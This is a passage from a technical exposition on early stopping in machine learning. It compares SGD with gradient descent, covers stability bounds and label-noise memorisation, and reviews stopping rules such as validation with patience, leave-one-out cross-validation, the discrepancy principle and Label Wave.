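Whether halving the step size helps depends on the noise level. With eigenvalues $i^{-2}$, $D$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\eta N}$, so halving $\eta$ reduces the fitted noise by 29%. If the signal variance in direction $i$ falls as $i^{-3}$, halving $\eta$ also doubles the remaining signal. The table applies these factors to a case where the remaining signal is 0.02 and $D/N$ is 0.04 before halving.

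| Noise variance | Step size | Remaining signal | Fitted noise | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $\eta$ | 0.020 | 0.160 | 0.180 |
| 4 | $\eta/2$ | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.153 |
| 0.25 | $\eta$ | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| 0.25 | $\eta/2$ | 0.040 | 0.007 | 0.047 |

For this spectrum and signal, halving the step size helps only if the fitted noise is more than about 3.4 times the remaining signal.

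When noise is low, a larger step would be better, but $\eta$ soon reaches its upper limit. With 1,000 examples and eigenvalues $i^{-2}$, $\eta N$ can be at most about 22, so only the first four directions are above the threshold. Further passes could then recover signal that one pass leaves unlearned. This matters most when much of the signal lies in directions with small eigenvalues. For $a = 2$ and $r = 0.1$ in the notation used for GD's error rates, the excess risk after one pass falls no faster than about $n^{-0.20}$, compared with $n^{-0.29}$ for GD. If the constants are equal, these rates differ by a factor of 3.3 at a million examples.

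### Many passes over the same data

Zou and colleagues analyse SGD with a constant step size that draws a random training example at every step, so that $n$ draws make up one pass on average. For overparametrised linear regression, they prove that

$$\text{expected excess risk of SGD} = \text{excess risk of GD} + \text{fluctuation error},$$

where both methods use the same step size and number of steps. The fluctuation error is never negative. Averaged over the random draws, the SGD weights follow the GD weights exactly, and random deviations from that average can only increase the expected squared error.

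The case of nearly perpendicular inputs shows how the fluctuation error develops. Let $T$ be the step size multiplied by the number of passes. For an example whose target has size 1, the variance of its prediction over the random draws is approximately

$$e^{-2T}\bigl(e^{\eta T}-1\bigr) \approx \eta\, T e^{-2T}.$$

With a step size of 0.1, the variance is close to its maximum of 0.019 after five passes and has fallen to 0.00003 after fifty. Halving the step size and doubling the number of passes would roughly halve the maximum.

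In this case, the fluctuation comes entirely from drawing some examples more often than others. If SGD instead shuffled the data and used every example once per epoch, there would be no fluctuation at the end of each epoch. Overlapping inputs are harder to analyse, and Zou and colleagues leave open whether shuffling reduces the excess risk in general.

Although GD has a lower excess risk after the same number of steps, SGD's steps are much cheaper. Take eigenvalues $i^{-2}$ and a signal with no preferred direction. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds of Zou and colleagues give an excess risk of order $n^{-1/2}$ after $n$ steps of GD, or after $n^{1.5}$ steps of SGD with a step size smaller by a factor of $\sqrt n$. For 10,000 examples:

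| Method | Steps | Passes | Gradient evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GD | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 million |
| SGD | 1 million | 100 | 1 million |

These figures come from upper bounds, so SGD may need fewer steps. Both methods have the same training time (step size multiplied by number of steps), but their numbers of epochs differ by a factor of 100. A recommended number of epochs is therefore of little use without the step size and batch size.

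The usable range of training times can be wide. Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Data-Algorithm Dependent Generalization*, study GD on power-law spectra, for which interpolation is not benign. They prove that the excess risk goes to zero as $n$ grows if the number of steps stays well above $1/\eta$ and well below $n/\eta$. With a step size of 0.01 and 10,000 examples, those limits are 100 and a million steps.

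Early stopping can reduce error even when overfitting is benign, as it is with eigenvalues $i^{-1}\ln^{-3}(i+1)$. In the bounds of Zou and colleagues, noise then adds an error of order $1/\ln n$ if SGD trains forever, but only $1/\ln^3 n$ with a suitable step size and stopping time. For a million examples, these terms are 0.072 and 0.0004, ignoring constants, while the error from unlearned signal is 0.005 in both cases. The fluctuation error has vanished by the end of training, so the additional error comes from the interpolating solution itself, and GD would have it too.

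### Stability bounds

Stability bounds limit the generalisation gap by asking how much the trained model would change if one training example were different. Hardt, Recht and Singer applied this idea to SGD in 2016. For a smooth convex loss whose gradients have length at most $L$, the argument is short:

1. Run SGD on two training sets that differ in one example, using the same sequence of draws.
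2. A step on a shared example doesn't move the two sets of weights further apart, if the step size is small enough.
3. With probability $1/n$, SGD draws the example that differs, and the distance grows by at most $2\eta L$.
4. After $T$ steps, the expected distance is at most $2L/n$ times the sum of the step sizes. Multiplying by $L$ bounds the difference in loss, and with it the expected generalisation gap.

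With $L = 1$, 10,000 examples and a step size of 0.01, each pass adds 0.02 to the bound. After 50 passes the bound reaches 1, which is too large to constrain an error rate.

If the loss is not smooth, one extra pass can greatly increase the excess risk. In convex problems, a step size of order $1/\sqrt n$ gives the best guaranteed excess risk after one pass, also of order $1/\sqrt n$. *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) proves that with the same step size, the excess risk can be of constant order after the second pass, whether or not SGD reshuffles the data. For smooth losses, the stability bound after two passes is only $4L^2/\sqrt n$, so these worst cases presumably need losses with kinks or very sharp curvature. Linear models with squared or logistic loss have neither when the inputs are bounded.

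The losses of neural networks aren't convex, and for them the original argument requires step sizes that shrink like $1/t$. Such step sizes add up to only about 14 times the first one after a million steps, which is too little for good training. Lei, Jin and Ying (2022), in *Stability and Generalization Analysis of Gradient Methods for Shallow Neural Networks*, avoid this restriction for networks with one wide hidden layer, a smooth activation function and squared loss. For GD with a constant step size, their bound on the gap is, up to constants,

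$$\frac{\eta}{n}\left(1+\frac{\eta t}{n}\right)\sum_{j<t}\hat R(w_j).$$

Each step increases the bound in proportion to the current training error. Without noise, this error can go to zero, and the bound may almost stop growing. Noisy targets keep the error near the noise floor until the network starts to fit them individually, so the bound grows at a steady rate during that time.

Lei and colleagues balance this growth against the error from stopping too soon. If a network with weights of bounded size achieves the lowest possible risk, the best total training time $\eta t$ is of order $\sqrt n$ when that risk is positive and $n$ when it is zero. The excess risk is then of order $1/\sqrt n$ or $1/n$, respectively. With 10,000 examples, ignoring constant factors, the training time is 100 and the excess risk 0.01 with noise, compared with 10,000 and 0.0001 without. The number of hidden units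 must be of order $(\eta t)^3$, which is a million even in the noisy case.

In this analysis, SGD achieves the same orders, on average over its iterates, in about $n$ steps with or without noise. The step size has to be of order $1/\sqrt n$ with noise but can be constant without it.

A growing stability bound doesn't show that longer training is harmful. Zou and colleagues point out that such bounds cover the worst case and don't distinguish GD from SGD. In linear regression with a benign spectrum, the bound grows without limit while the excess risk stays small.

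### When one pass can beat gradient descent

For SGD that draws repeatedly from a fixed training set, the decomposition of Zou and colleagues suggests that GD is always better than SGD if computation is ignored. Wu and colleagues found that neither method is always better, but their result is for a single pass, in which every example is new.

In one example where GD does worse than SGD, the data have one signal direction with eigenvalue $n^{-0.9}$ and true weight $n^{0.45}$, so the signal has variance 1. The data also have at least $n^2$ directions without signal, whose variances add up to about 1. GD has an excess risk of at least order $n^{-0.2}$ at any stopping time, even if the targets contain no noise. One pass of SGD achieves an excess risk of order $(\ln n)/n$.

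GD fails here because the long tail acts as a ridge penalty of about $1/n$. The model fits part of each training target using the tail of that example's own input, which leaves a smaller residual from which to learn the signal weight. At the end of training, the signal weight is too small by a fraction of about $n^{-0.1}$, which squares to $n^{-0.2}$. In single-pass SGD, the tail of each new input is almost perpendicular to all earlier inputs. The new example's residual therefore still contains all of the unlearned signal, so SGD can keep correcting the signal weight.

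This advantage appears only with enormous samples. With a million examples, GD trained to the end leaves about 4% of the signal variance unexplained, whereas the formula for SGD gives 75%, because the signal's eigenvalue is so small that SGD hardly learns it in one pass. Leaving aside unknown constants, SGD overtakes GD only at around $10^{30}$ examples. The construction proves that GD is not always better than single-pass SGD, but it is no reason to prefer a single pass on a real dataset.

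GD is at most a constant factor worse than one-pass SGD if the spectrum decays fast and without large gaps. The exact condition is that, for every threshold $\mu$ below the largest eigenvalue, the eigenvalues below $\mu$ sum to at most a constant times $\mu$ times the number of eigenvalues above $\mu$. Exponential spectra and power laws $i^{-a}$ with $a > 1$ satisfy this, but the long flat tails that make overfitting benign do not. Under this condition, every step size for SGD has a matching stopping time for GD, whatever the true weights are.

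### When networks memorise wrong labels

In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) measured how the timing of memorisation changes with the noise level. They trained a network with two hidden layers and 670,000 weights on the 60,000 MNIST digits, replacing a share of the labels with random wrong ones. They used Adam with a constant step size of 0.001 and batches of 256 images, and ran each condition ten times for 200 epochs. The table gives averages, with accuracy measured on correct test labels.

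| Wrong labels | Best test accuracy | Epoch of best accuracy | Epoch when half the wrong labels are memorised | Epoch when 90% are memorised | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97.3% | 5.6 | 18.2 | 44.2 | 85.5% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 4.9 | 20.1 | 44.5 | 65.9% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 4.1 | 20.9 | 49.8 | 43.0% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 3.1 | 23.2 | 71.8 | 20.0% |

With more label noise, the best stopping time came earlier, as in linear regression, but the network took longer to memorise the wrong labels. At epoch 5 with 20% wrong labels, it still assigned 96% of the mislabelled training images to their true class, and its training accuracy was 79%, close to the 80% a perfect classifier would score. At the higher noise levels, the clean error at the end of training was close to the share of wrong labels, as it would be for a model that copies the label of the nearest training image.

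Xu and colleagues saw a similar decline in a convolutional network trained with SGD on MNIST with 20% label noise. Its test error was 19.9% at the end of training, compared with 2.88% for the best iterate.

A larger batch reduces the randomness of each step but leaves fewer steps per epoch. If the step size grows in proportion to the batch size, the training time per epoch and the fluctuation error both stay roughly constant. In the deep networks of Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, enlarging the batches eightfold made little difference to the late test error, with or without this scaling. Whether memorisation does harm therefore seems to depend more on the architecture and the type of noise than on the batch size, at least over this range.

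The choice of optimiser can affect whether training reaches interpolation. None of Baygorrea and Gomes's noisy runs with Adam and the constant step size reached 99.9% training accuracy, but runs using SGD with momentum did. One likely reason is that Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so its steps don't shrink in proportion to the residuals.

Networks don't always learn the correct labels first. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that on modular arithmetic tasks, networks fitted the noisy labels before the clean ones, both with full-batch training and with SGD. A three-layer network trained on MNIST with full batches showed the same order. The paper's explanation is that wrongly labelled examples can produce larger gradients than correctly labelled ones. If a network fits the noisy labels first, stopping early can't separate the rule from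 the noise.

### New label flips at every step

Deliberately flipping some training labels can improve generalisation, provided that the flips change from step to step. Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, prove this for a two-layer convolutional network whose inputs again consist of a signal patch and a noise patch. The original labels are all correct, but the signal is weak. With 10,000 examples, the signal patch can be at most about a hundredth as long as the noise patch.

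Plain GD fits the training labels by memorising the noise patches. This brings the residuals close to zero before the network has learned the signal, and the test error is at least 24%. Stopping earlier would probably not help, because memorisation dominates from the start.

Huang and colleagues' modified version flips each label with a small probability $p$, independently at every step. Suppose $p = 0.1$ and the network's confidence in a training label is 0.99. On average, the flipped labels then push the confidence down about eleven times as strongly as the unflipped ones push it up. The two effects balance at a confidence of 0.9, which limits how much the network can memorise the noise patches. The residuals never vanish, and the gradient keeps strengthening the signal, which all examples share. The training loss stays above a positive constant, while the test error goes to zero if the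 number of dimensions is much larger than $n^2$.

On CIFAR-10 images with added high-frequency noise, VGG-16, a standard deep network, also reached higher test accuracy with this method than with plain GD. The advantage grew with the amount of noise in the images.

The benefit of randomly flipping labels at every step is compatible with the harm from wrong labels in the data. A wrong label that stays the same pushes the weights in the same direction in every epoch, so the network can eventually fit it, as in the later stage of training in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*. When the flips change at every step, the network has no fixed wrong answer to memorise. Their average effect is the same as that of label smoothing, which replaces a label of 1 with a slightly smaller value. The flips don't correct labels that were already wrong, because with a flip probability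 of $p = 0.1$ the network still trains on the original wrong label in nine steps out of ten.

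## Choosing a stopping rule

The oracle stopping time is unknown in practice, so practitioners need a substitute. They can estimate the population risk from held-out examples or by cross-validation, compare the training error with a known noise level, or look for signs during training that the model has started to fit noise. Held-out examples are the usual choice because they work with almost any model and loss.

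### A validation set with patience

The standard procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside a validation set and a separate test set at random.
2. Compute the validation error after every epoch, or after a fixed number of steps.
3. If the error is the lowest so far, save the weights and set a counter to zero. Otherwise, add one to the counter.
4. Stop when the counter reaches $k$, the patience, and restore the saved weights.

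*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) warns against using the same examples for validation and testing, because the lowest of many noisy error estimates is usually too low. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and their validation errors scatter independently with a standard deviation of 0.25 percentage points, the lowest measured error is on average about half a point below the true error.

Choosing the patience involves a trade-off between accuracy and computing time. In a 1998 comparison of stopping criteria, Prechelt found that slower criteria gave slightly better networks but took much longer. Because the procedure restores the best checkpoint, too long a patience mostly wastes computation, whereas too short a patience can end training at a random bump in the validation curve. On some tasks the validation error rises and later falls again, so even a long patience may end training too soon.

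The validation score should match the model's purpose. If the predicted probabilities matter, Berta and colleagues' results favour choosing the epoch by the validation loss after temperature scaling. Early stopping can also make performance worse. *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026) compared early stopping on the validation loss with a fixed 300 iterations on METABRIC, a set of breast cancer records. Performance generally fell with early stopping, especially for the network DeSurv, although another network, DeepHit, ranked patients' risks slightly better. The benchmark chose the networks' other settings by a different score, so adding early stopping meant selecting each model by two criteria.

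Holding out more data makes the choice of checkpoint more reliable but leaves less for training. In *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 40% label noise. The selected networks averaged 80.3% test accuracy with 5% of the training data held out and 77.4% with 30%.

A very small validation set can make the results of early stopping erratic. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2025), in *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks*, compared validation splits of 10% and 1% on CIFAR-10 with 17% wrong labels. For a small Vision Transformer, test accuracy varied across three runs by 0.3 points with the larger validation set and by 3.1 points with the smaller one. But for a convolutional network, the smaller set gave slightly higher accuracy.

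To use the held-out data for training too, one can train again on all the labelled examples for about the same training time. The best stopping time will be slightly later because there are more data. In the least-squares formula for one direction, going from 4,000 to 5,000 examples delays it by at most $0.22/\lambda$. But no validation data remain to check the second run.

### Validation labels that contain noise

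Random label flips with probability $p$ shrink the expected differences between models by the factor $1-2p$ without changing the models' ranking. The validation set must therefore be large enough to detect the smaller differences.

Suppose two checkpoints have clean errors of 10% and 11%, $p$ is 0.2, and the validation set contains 5,000 examples from two classes. The expected noisy errors are 26.0% and 26.6%. The standard error of the first is

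$$\sqrt{\frac{0.26 \times 0.74}{5000}} = 0.0062,$$

or 0.62 points, which is slightly more than the 0.6 points that separate the checkpoints. This makes the validation set look too small.

The comparison is more precise than that, because both checkpoints are tested on the same examples. An example on which they agree adds equally to both errors, so only disagreements affect the difference. If they disagree on a share $q$ of the examples and their expected errors differ by $D$, the standard error of the measured difference is $\sqrt{(q-D^2)/5000}$. When they disagree on 3% of the examples, it is only 0.24 percentage points. The table gives this standard error and the approximate chance that the better checkpoint has the lower validation error.

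| Comparison | Clean labels: standard error | Chance of correct ranking | Noisy labels: standard error | Chance of correct ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate validation sets | 0.61 points | 95% | 0.88 points | 75% |
| Same set, disagreement on 10% | 0.45 points | 99% | 0.45 points | 91% |
| Same set, disagreement on 3% | 0.24 points | Over 99.9% | 0.24 points | 99% |

In the paired comparison, label flips hardly change the standard error but shrink the difference from 1 point to 0.6. Detecting the difference with the same certainty therefore takes $1/0.6^2$, or about 2.8, times as many examples. Correcting the labels of 1,800 validation examples would make them about as informative as all 5,000 noisy ones.

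*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) concludes that even a small noisy validation set is reliable for choosing when to stop training. That conclusion depends on the type of noise. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that only uniform, symmetric noise guarantees, for any models and data, that the model with the lowest risk on noisy labels also has the lowest risk on clean labels.

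Other kinds of noise can reverse the ranking. Suppose half of the photographs show cats and half show dogs, and annotators label 40% of the cats "dog" but never mislabel a dog. Model A misclassifies only 5% of the dogs, and model B misclassifies only 15% of the cats, so their clean errors are 2.5% and 7.5%. Calling a dog a cat always disagrees with the label, whereas calling a cat a dog raises the chance of disagreement only from 40% to 60%. The noisy errors are therefore 22.5% for A and 21.5% for B, and validation on the noisy labels would select B, even though its clean error is three times as high.

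Such reversals also occur in experiments. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* describes decision trees trained with 42% pairwise noise, in which all mislabelled examples of a class get the same wrong label. The tree depth with the best accuracy on noisy validation labels had a clean accuracy 18% below the best. In *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021), one image classifier scored higher than another on validation labels with 40% image-dependent noise (46.5% against 45.9%) but lower on the correct labels (65.8% against 69.9%).

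If annotators make systematic mistakes and the goal is to predict the true class, it is safer to relabel a random sample of examples carefully and validate on those. If the model will have to predict labels from the same noisy process, the validation error on noisy labels already measures the right quantity.

### Cross-validation along the training path

Cross-validation can choose a stopping time without permanently holding out part of a small dataset. In $K$-fold cross-validation, the practitioner splits the data into $K$ parts and trains $K$ times, leaving out a different part each time. The practitioner then averages the errors on the left-out parts for each training step, and stops a final run on all the data at the step where this average was lowest.

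Each cross-validation run trains on fewer examples than the final run, which matters when the number of features is comparable to the number of examples. Take 3,000 examples and 6,000 independent features of variance 1, with a total squared signal weight of 25 and noise variance 1. At the end of training, the minimum-norm solution misses half the signal, and its risk is $12.5 + 1 + 1 = 14.5$, where the last two terms come from fitting noise in the training targets and from noise in new targets. With five folds, each run trains on 2,400 examples and ends at a risk of about 16.7. Both risks are 26 before training, so the gap between them grows from zero to about 2.2 by the end, which could move the apparent best stopping time.

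Leave-one-out cross-validation nearly removes this bias by leaving out a single example at a time. If $w_t^{(-i)}$ denotes the weights at time $t$ after training without example $i$, the risk estimate is

$$\hat R_{\text{loo}}(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i - x_i^\top w_t^{(-i)}\bigr)^2.$$

Done naively, this requires $n$ training runs. Generalised cross-validation (GCV) is a popular approximation that needs only one. For GD on the squared loss, with $s_i(t)$ the spectral filter in direction $i$, it divides the training error by a correction for the fitted fraction:

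$$\text{GCV}(t) = \frac{\hat R(w_t)}{\bigl(1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i(t)\bigr)^2}.$$

Generalised cross-validation (GCV) works well for ridge regression, but in *Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent*, Patil, Wu and Tibshirani (2024) prove that for early-stopped gradient descent it fails to converge to the true risk at almost every stopping time. The proof assumes Gaussian features of equal variance, a correct linear model and very small steps, with the numbers of examples and features growing in proportion. In their simulation with 3,000 examples and 6,000 features, GCV was far from the true risk, while the leave-one-out estimate stayed accurate throughout training.

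GCV fails here because nearly all of the residual late in training lies in the direction that GD learns most slowly. If a fraction $u$ of that direction is still unfitted, noise alone contributes about $\sigma^2u^2/n$ to the training error. The unfitted fraction averaged over all $n$ directions is about $u/n$, and GCV divides the training error by the square of this average, so its risk estimate is at least $n\sigma^2$ on average. With 3,000 examples and noise variance 1, that estimate is 3,000 or more, while the true risk is about 14.5. Ridge regression avoids the problem because its unfitted fractions $\mu/(\lambda_i+\mu)$ shrink at the same rate in every direction as the penalty $\mu$ goes to zero.

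Patil and colleagues prove that the leave-one-out estimate converges to the true risk at all stopping times simultaneously. In the limit, stopping where the estimate is lowest therefore gives the same risk as stopping where the true risk is lowest. The result holds even if the true relationship is nonlinear, provided the features and the noise do not have heavy tails. The individual leave-one-out errors also provide prediction intervals with the right coverage in large samples.

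For ridge regression, dividing each training residual by one minus that example's influence on its own prediction gives the exact leave-one-out error. This shortcut is not exact for gradient descent, because leaving out an example has the same effect as replacing its target at every step with the current leave-one-out prediction, which changes during training. Patil and colleagues provide an exact method for gradient descent that takes less computation than $n$ separate runs. Their method applies to least squares, so for deep networks a fixed validation set is usually the only practical option.

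### Stopping at the noise level

If the noise variance $\sigma^2$ in a regression problem is known, for example from repeated measurements, a model can be trained on all the data and stopped when its mean squared error on the training set falls to $\sigma^2$. This rule, called the discrepancy principle, comes from the theory of inverse problems, which concern recovering a signal from indirect, noisy measurements.

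Celisse and Wahl (2020), in *Analyzing the discrepancy principle for kernelized spectral filter learning algorithms*, explain why this is a sensible time to stop. At time $t$, the model leaves a fraction $1-s_i$ of both the signal and the noise unfitted in direction $i$. If $B(t)$ is the error from the remaining signal, the expected training error is

$$B(t) + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_i(1-s_i)^2 = \sigma^2 + B(t) - \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_i(2s_i - s_i^2).$$

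One rule stops training when the mean squared training error falls to the noise variance $\sigma^2$. For gradient descent on a linear model with squared loss and independent noise, the expected training error at time $t$ is $B(t) + \sigma^2 - \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_i (2s_i - s_i^2)$, where $B(t)$ is the error from signal not yet fitted and $s_i$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the targets' component along the $i$-th kernel eigenvector that the model has fitted. This expected error equals $\sigma^2$ when $B(t)$ equals $\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_i (2s_i - s_i^2)$, which lies between $V(t)$ and $2V(t)$, where $V(t) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_i s_i$. The error from fitted noise is $\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_i s_i^2$, which is at most $V(t)$. The rule therefore stops training when the remaining signal roughly balances an upper bound on the fitted noise.

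At that time, the excess risk at the training inputs is at most three times the lowest value of $B(t)+V(t)$. At any earlier time, at least as much signal remains, and at any later time, $V$ is at least as large. Unlike the rule of Yao and colleagues, this one doesn't require knowing how smooth the target is.

The bound can be loose when GD has fitted many directions slightly, because $V$ grows with $s_i$ while the fitted noise grows only with $s_i^2$. In the example with one signal direction and 99 noise directions, the expected training error reaches the noise variance of 1 at time 1.6, when the excess risk is 0.047, about four times its lowest value.

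Chance variation in the noise causes a larger problem. For $n$ examples with Gaussian noise, the mean squared noise varies around $\sigma^2$ with a standard deviation of $\sigma^2\sqrt{2/n}$, which is 0.14 for 100 examples and a variance of 1. If the mean squared noise in a sample is 1.14, the rule stops training at about time 6. If it is 0.86, the rule stops training at about time 0.9, where the excess risk is 0.17, fifteen times the lowest value.

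Celisse and Wahl prove that the rule's excess risk is at most a constant times the best possible, plus a term of order $\sigma^2/\sqrt n$ that cannot be improved. This term does not slow the convergence rate when the target is so hard to learn that the error falls no faster than $n^{-1/2}$ even with the best stopping time. For eigenvalues $i^{-a}$, this condition is $r \le 1/(2a)$ in the notation used for GD's error rates.

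For smoother targets, the extra term dominates. In the earlier case of functions on $[0,1]$ with a million training examples, it is 0.001, while the error at the best stopping time is 0.0001, ignoring constants. To fix this, Celisse and Wahl smooth the residuals before comparing them with the noise level. Smoothing gives less weight to the slow directions, where the residual is mostly noise, and restores optimal rates for a range of smoother targets.

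### The discrepancy principle under SGD

SGD complicates the rule because its random steps affect the training residual as well as the weights. Jahn and Jin (2020) studied SGD with shrinking step sizes in *On the Discrepancy Principle for Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They proved that, as the noise goes to zero, the rule ends training within a bounded number of steps with probability approaching 1 and the stopped weights converge to the true ones, but they did not establish the rate of convergence. Their convergence proof needs two independent runs, one to find the stopping time and another to stop there, although a single run worked in their experiments.

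Jahn, Pillaud-Vivien and Schertzer (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Early Stopping for SGD via the Discrepancy Principle*, prove an error rate for SGD with a constant step size $\gamma$ that uses one random example per step. The root-mean-square noise in the targets is at most $\delta$, a known number. Training stops at the first step where

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i^\top w_k-y_i)^2} \;\le\; C\delta,$$

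with a safety factor $C$ above 1.

The oracle time in this setting balances two errors in the weights. The source condition, with size $\rho$ and smoothness $r$, limits the error from unlearned signal to order $\rho t^{-r}$. (This $r$ is smaller by one half than the $r$ in GD's error rates.) By time $t$, SGD has fitted most directions with eigenvalues above $1/t$. Fitting noise of size $\delta$ in a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ produces an error of up to $\delta/\sqrt\lambda$ in the weights, so the error from noise is of order $\delta\sqrt t$. Setting the two equal gives

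$$t_{\text{oracle}} = \left(\frac{\rho}{\delta}\right)^{2/(2r+1)}.$$

For $r=1/4$, the exponent is $4/3$. With $\rho=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, the oracle time is about 22, or 215 steps of size 0.1. Halving $\delta$ multiplies the time by $2^{4/3}$, or about 2.5, which gives 543 steps. The squared error in the weights is of order $\delta^2t_{\text{oracle}}$, which falls from 0.22 to 0.14.

Jahn and colleagues prove that the expected stopping time is at most a constant times $t_{\text{oracle}}$, and that the expected squared error in the weights is of the same order as at that time. The rule achieves this without using $r$ or $\rho$. The main conditions are:

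- The eigenvalues fall at least as fast as $i^{-\beta}$ for some $\beta>1$.
- The smoothness satisfies $2r<1-1/\beta$, so $r=1/4$ requires $\beta>2$.
- The quantity $\nu$ is at most $1/4$. It is half the product of the step size, the mean squared length of the inputs and a factor of at least 1 that measures how unevenly the eigenvectors spread over the examples.
- The safety factor $C$ is greater than $1/(1-\nu)$.

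The safety factor $C$ must exceed 1 because sampling noise can raise the expected squared residual to as much as about $1/(1-\nu)$ times the level of the unfitted noise. The theorem requires $C>1.14$ when $\nu=1/8$ and $C>1.33$ when $\nu=1/4$. The constants in the bounds grow when a few examples dominate an eigenvector. The measure of this concentration exceeded 1,000 on two designs built from real data, so the bounds may be loose in practice.

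In simulations with 256 runs per setting, Jahn and colleagues compared SGD with GD under the same rule and step size. Every run that met the theorem's conditions on $\nu$ and $C$ stopped. SGD's median number of steps was less than twice that of GD, and its median error was at most 1% higher. Outside those conditions, a safety factor close to 1 could fail. In one design where the model could not fit most of the noise, 98% of runs with $\nu=1/4$ and $C=1.01$ did not reach the threshold within the allotted steps. In another, where the model could interpolate, SGD with $\nu=3/4$ and $C=1.05$ took 90 times as many steps as GD and had twice the error.

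The theorem concerns errors in the weights under worst-case noise, which suits problems such as tomography, where the weights are the image to recover. It doesn't show that the rule is good for prediction when the noise is independent across examples. With $C=1.2$, training can stop at a mean squared residual of $1.44\sigma^2$. If the model has fitted almost none of the noise by then, the unlearned signal still adds about $0.44\sigma^2$ to the prediction error. A safety factor large enough for SGD can therefore stop training much too early for prediction.

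Checking the residual on all the data after every step would cancel much of SGD's speed advantage. Jahn and Jin suggest checking once per epoch, and the 2026 proof extends to periodic checks if the interval between them is at most the oracle time. The proof does not yet cover mini-batches or reshuffled passes, which most practitioners use.

### Signals from the training set alone

Heavily mislabelled data pose a difficulty for both approaches: holding out examples reduces an already unreliable training set, and the noise level may be unknown. Yuan and colleagues propose a rule, Label Wave, that uses only the network's predictions on its training images:

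1. After each epoch, count the training examples whose predicted class has changed since the previous epoch.
2. Average this count over the last few epochs.
3. Save the weights whenever the average reaches a new low.
4. Stop after a set number of checks without a new low, and restore the saved weights.

The count falls at first because the network learns shared patterns and its predictions settle. In the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, it rose again when the network began to fit wrong labels. The predictions for correctly labelled images also became unstable, and the network could no longer classify more than half of them correctly for eight epochs in a row. Much later, the count fell a second time as the network memorised individual labels, so the useful signal is the first minimum.

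Across noise levels from 20% to 80% on CIFAR-10, the selected network's test accuracy was on average less than one point below the best in its run. The result held for several architectures, optimisers and datasets, including one of news articles. With 40% label noise, Label Wave reached 81.6%, and the rule with a 5% validation set reached 80.3%. Part of this advantage comes from training on all the data. But prediction changes also ranked the checkpoints more accurately than validation did when Yuan and colleagues computed both on subsets of the same size.

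Hölzl and colleagues got less favourable results. They tested Label Wave on CIFAR-10 with 0%, 9% and 17% wrong labels and on ImageNet, using a Vision Transformer and a convolutional network. It never beat the better of the two validation splits. With 17% wrong labels, the convolutional network reached 81.2% accuracy with Label Wave and 82.3% with a 10% validation set. On ImageNet, the rule never stopped that network's training.

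The lower noise levels may explain part of the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues state that Label Wave doesn't apply when there is little or no label noise, or when strong regularisation prevents the unstable stage, and that stopping early may be unnecessary in those cases. The step size could also matter, because shrinking it would by itself reduce prediction changes and could hide the rise. Their basic experiments kept it fixed.

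Hölzl and colleagues compared Label Wave with their own rule, gradient-weight alignment. For each training example, their rule measures how closely the direction in which that example would change the last layer's weights agrees with the weights. Training stops when a summary of these values is highest. On the CIFAR-10 tasks, their rule averaged 0.4 points more than the 10% validation split. The three runs behind each average often differed by a point or more, so independent tests would be needed to confirm this small gain.

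### Matching the rule to the problem

| Situation | Suitable rule | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Enough labelled data to hold some out | Validation set with patience | Report the final error on a separate test set |
| Validation labels flipped at random | The same rule with more examples | All labels must be equally likely to flip |
| Systematic labelling mistakes | Validation on a carefully relabelled random sample | Noisy labels can favour the worse model |
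| Small dataset, least squares with GD | Leave-one-out cross-validation | GCV is unreliable for stopped GD |
| Regression with a known noise level and a hard target | Discrepancy principle | Smooth targets need smoothed residuals |
| Linear inverse problem solved by SGD | Discrepancy principle with $C>1/(1-\nu)$ | The guarantee covers the weights, not predictions |
| Many wrong labels and no data to spare | Label Wave | It can miss overfitting at low noise levels |

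## How stopping rules go wrong

A patience rule assumes that once the validation error has clearly risen, it won't fall below its earlier minimum. It also assumes that the validation labels are right on average, that the monitored score measures what matters, and that checkpoints from different epochs are comparable. Ordinary training runs can violate any of these assumptions.

### Epoch-wise double descent

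In some runs the test error falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues demonstrated it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in *Deep Double Descent* (2019). They trained ResNet-18s of different widths for up to 4,000 epochs with Adam and a constant step size of 0.0001, and five-layer convolutional networks for 500,000 steps of SGD. In the noisy runs, up to 20% of the training images had a randomly chosen wrong label.

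With 20% label noise on CIFAR-10, the way test error changed during training depended on the network's width. In the narrowest networks, it fell throughout training. Medium-sized networks, which could only just fit the training set, had the textbook U-shaped curve and did best when stopped early. In wide networks, test error peaked at about the time they fitted the training set and then fell again. With 10% noise, the error at the end of training could be lower than at the first minimum. Without added noise, test error did not fall a second time during training on either dataset.

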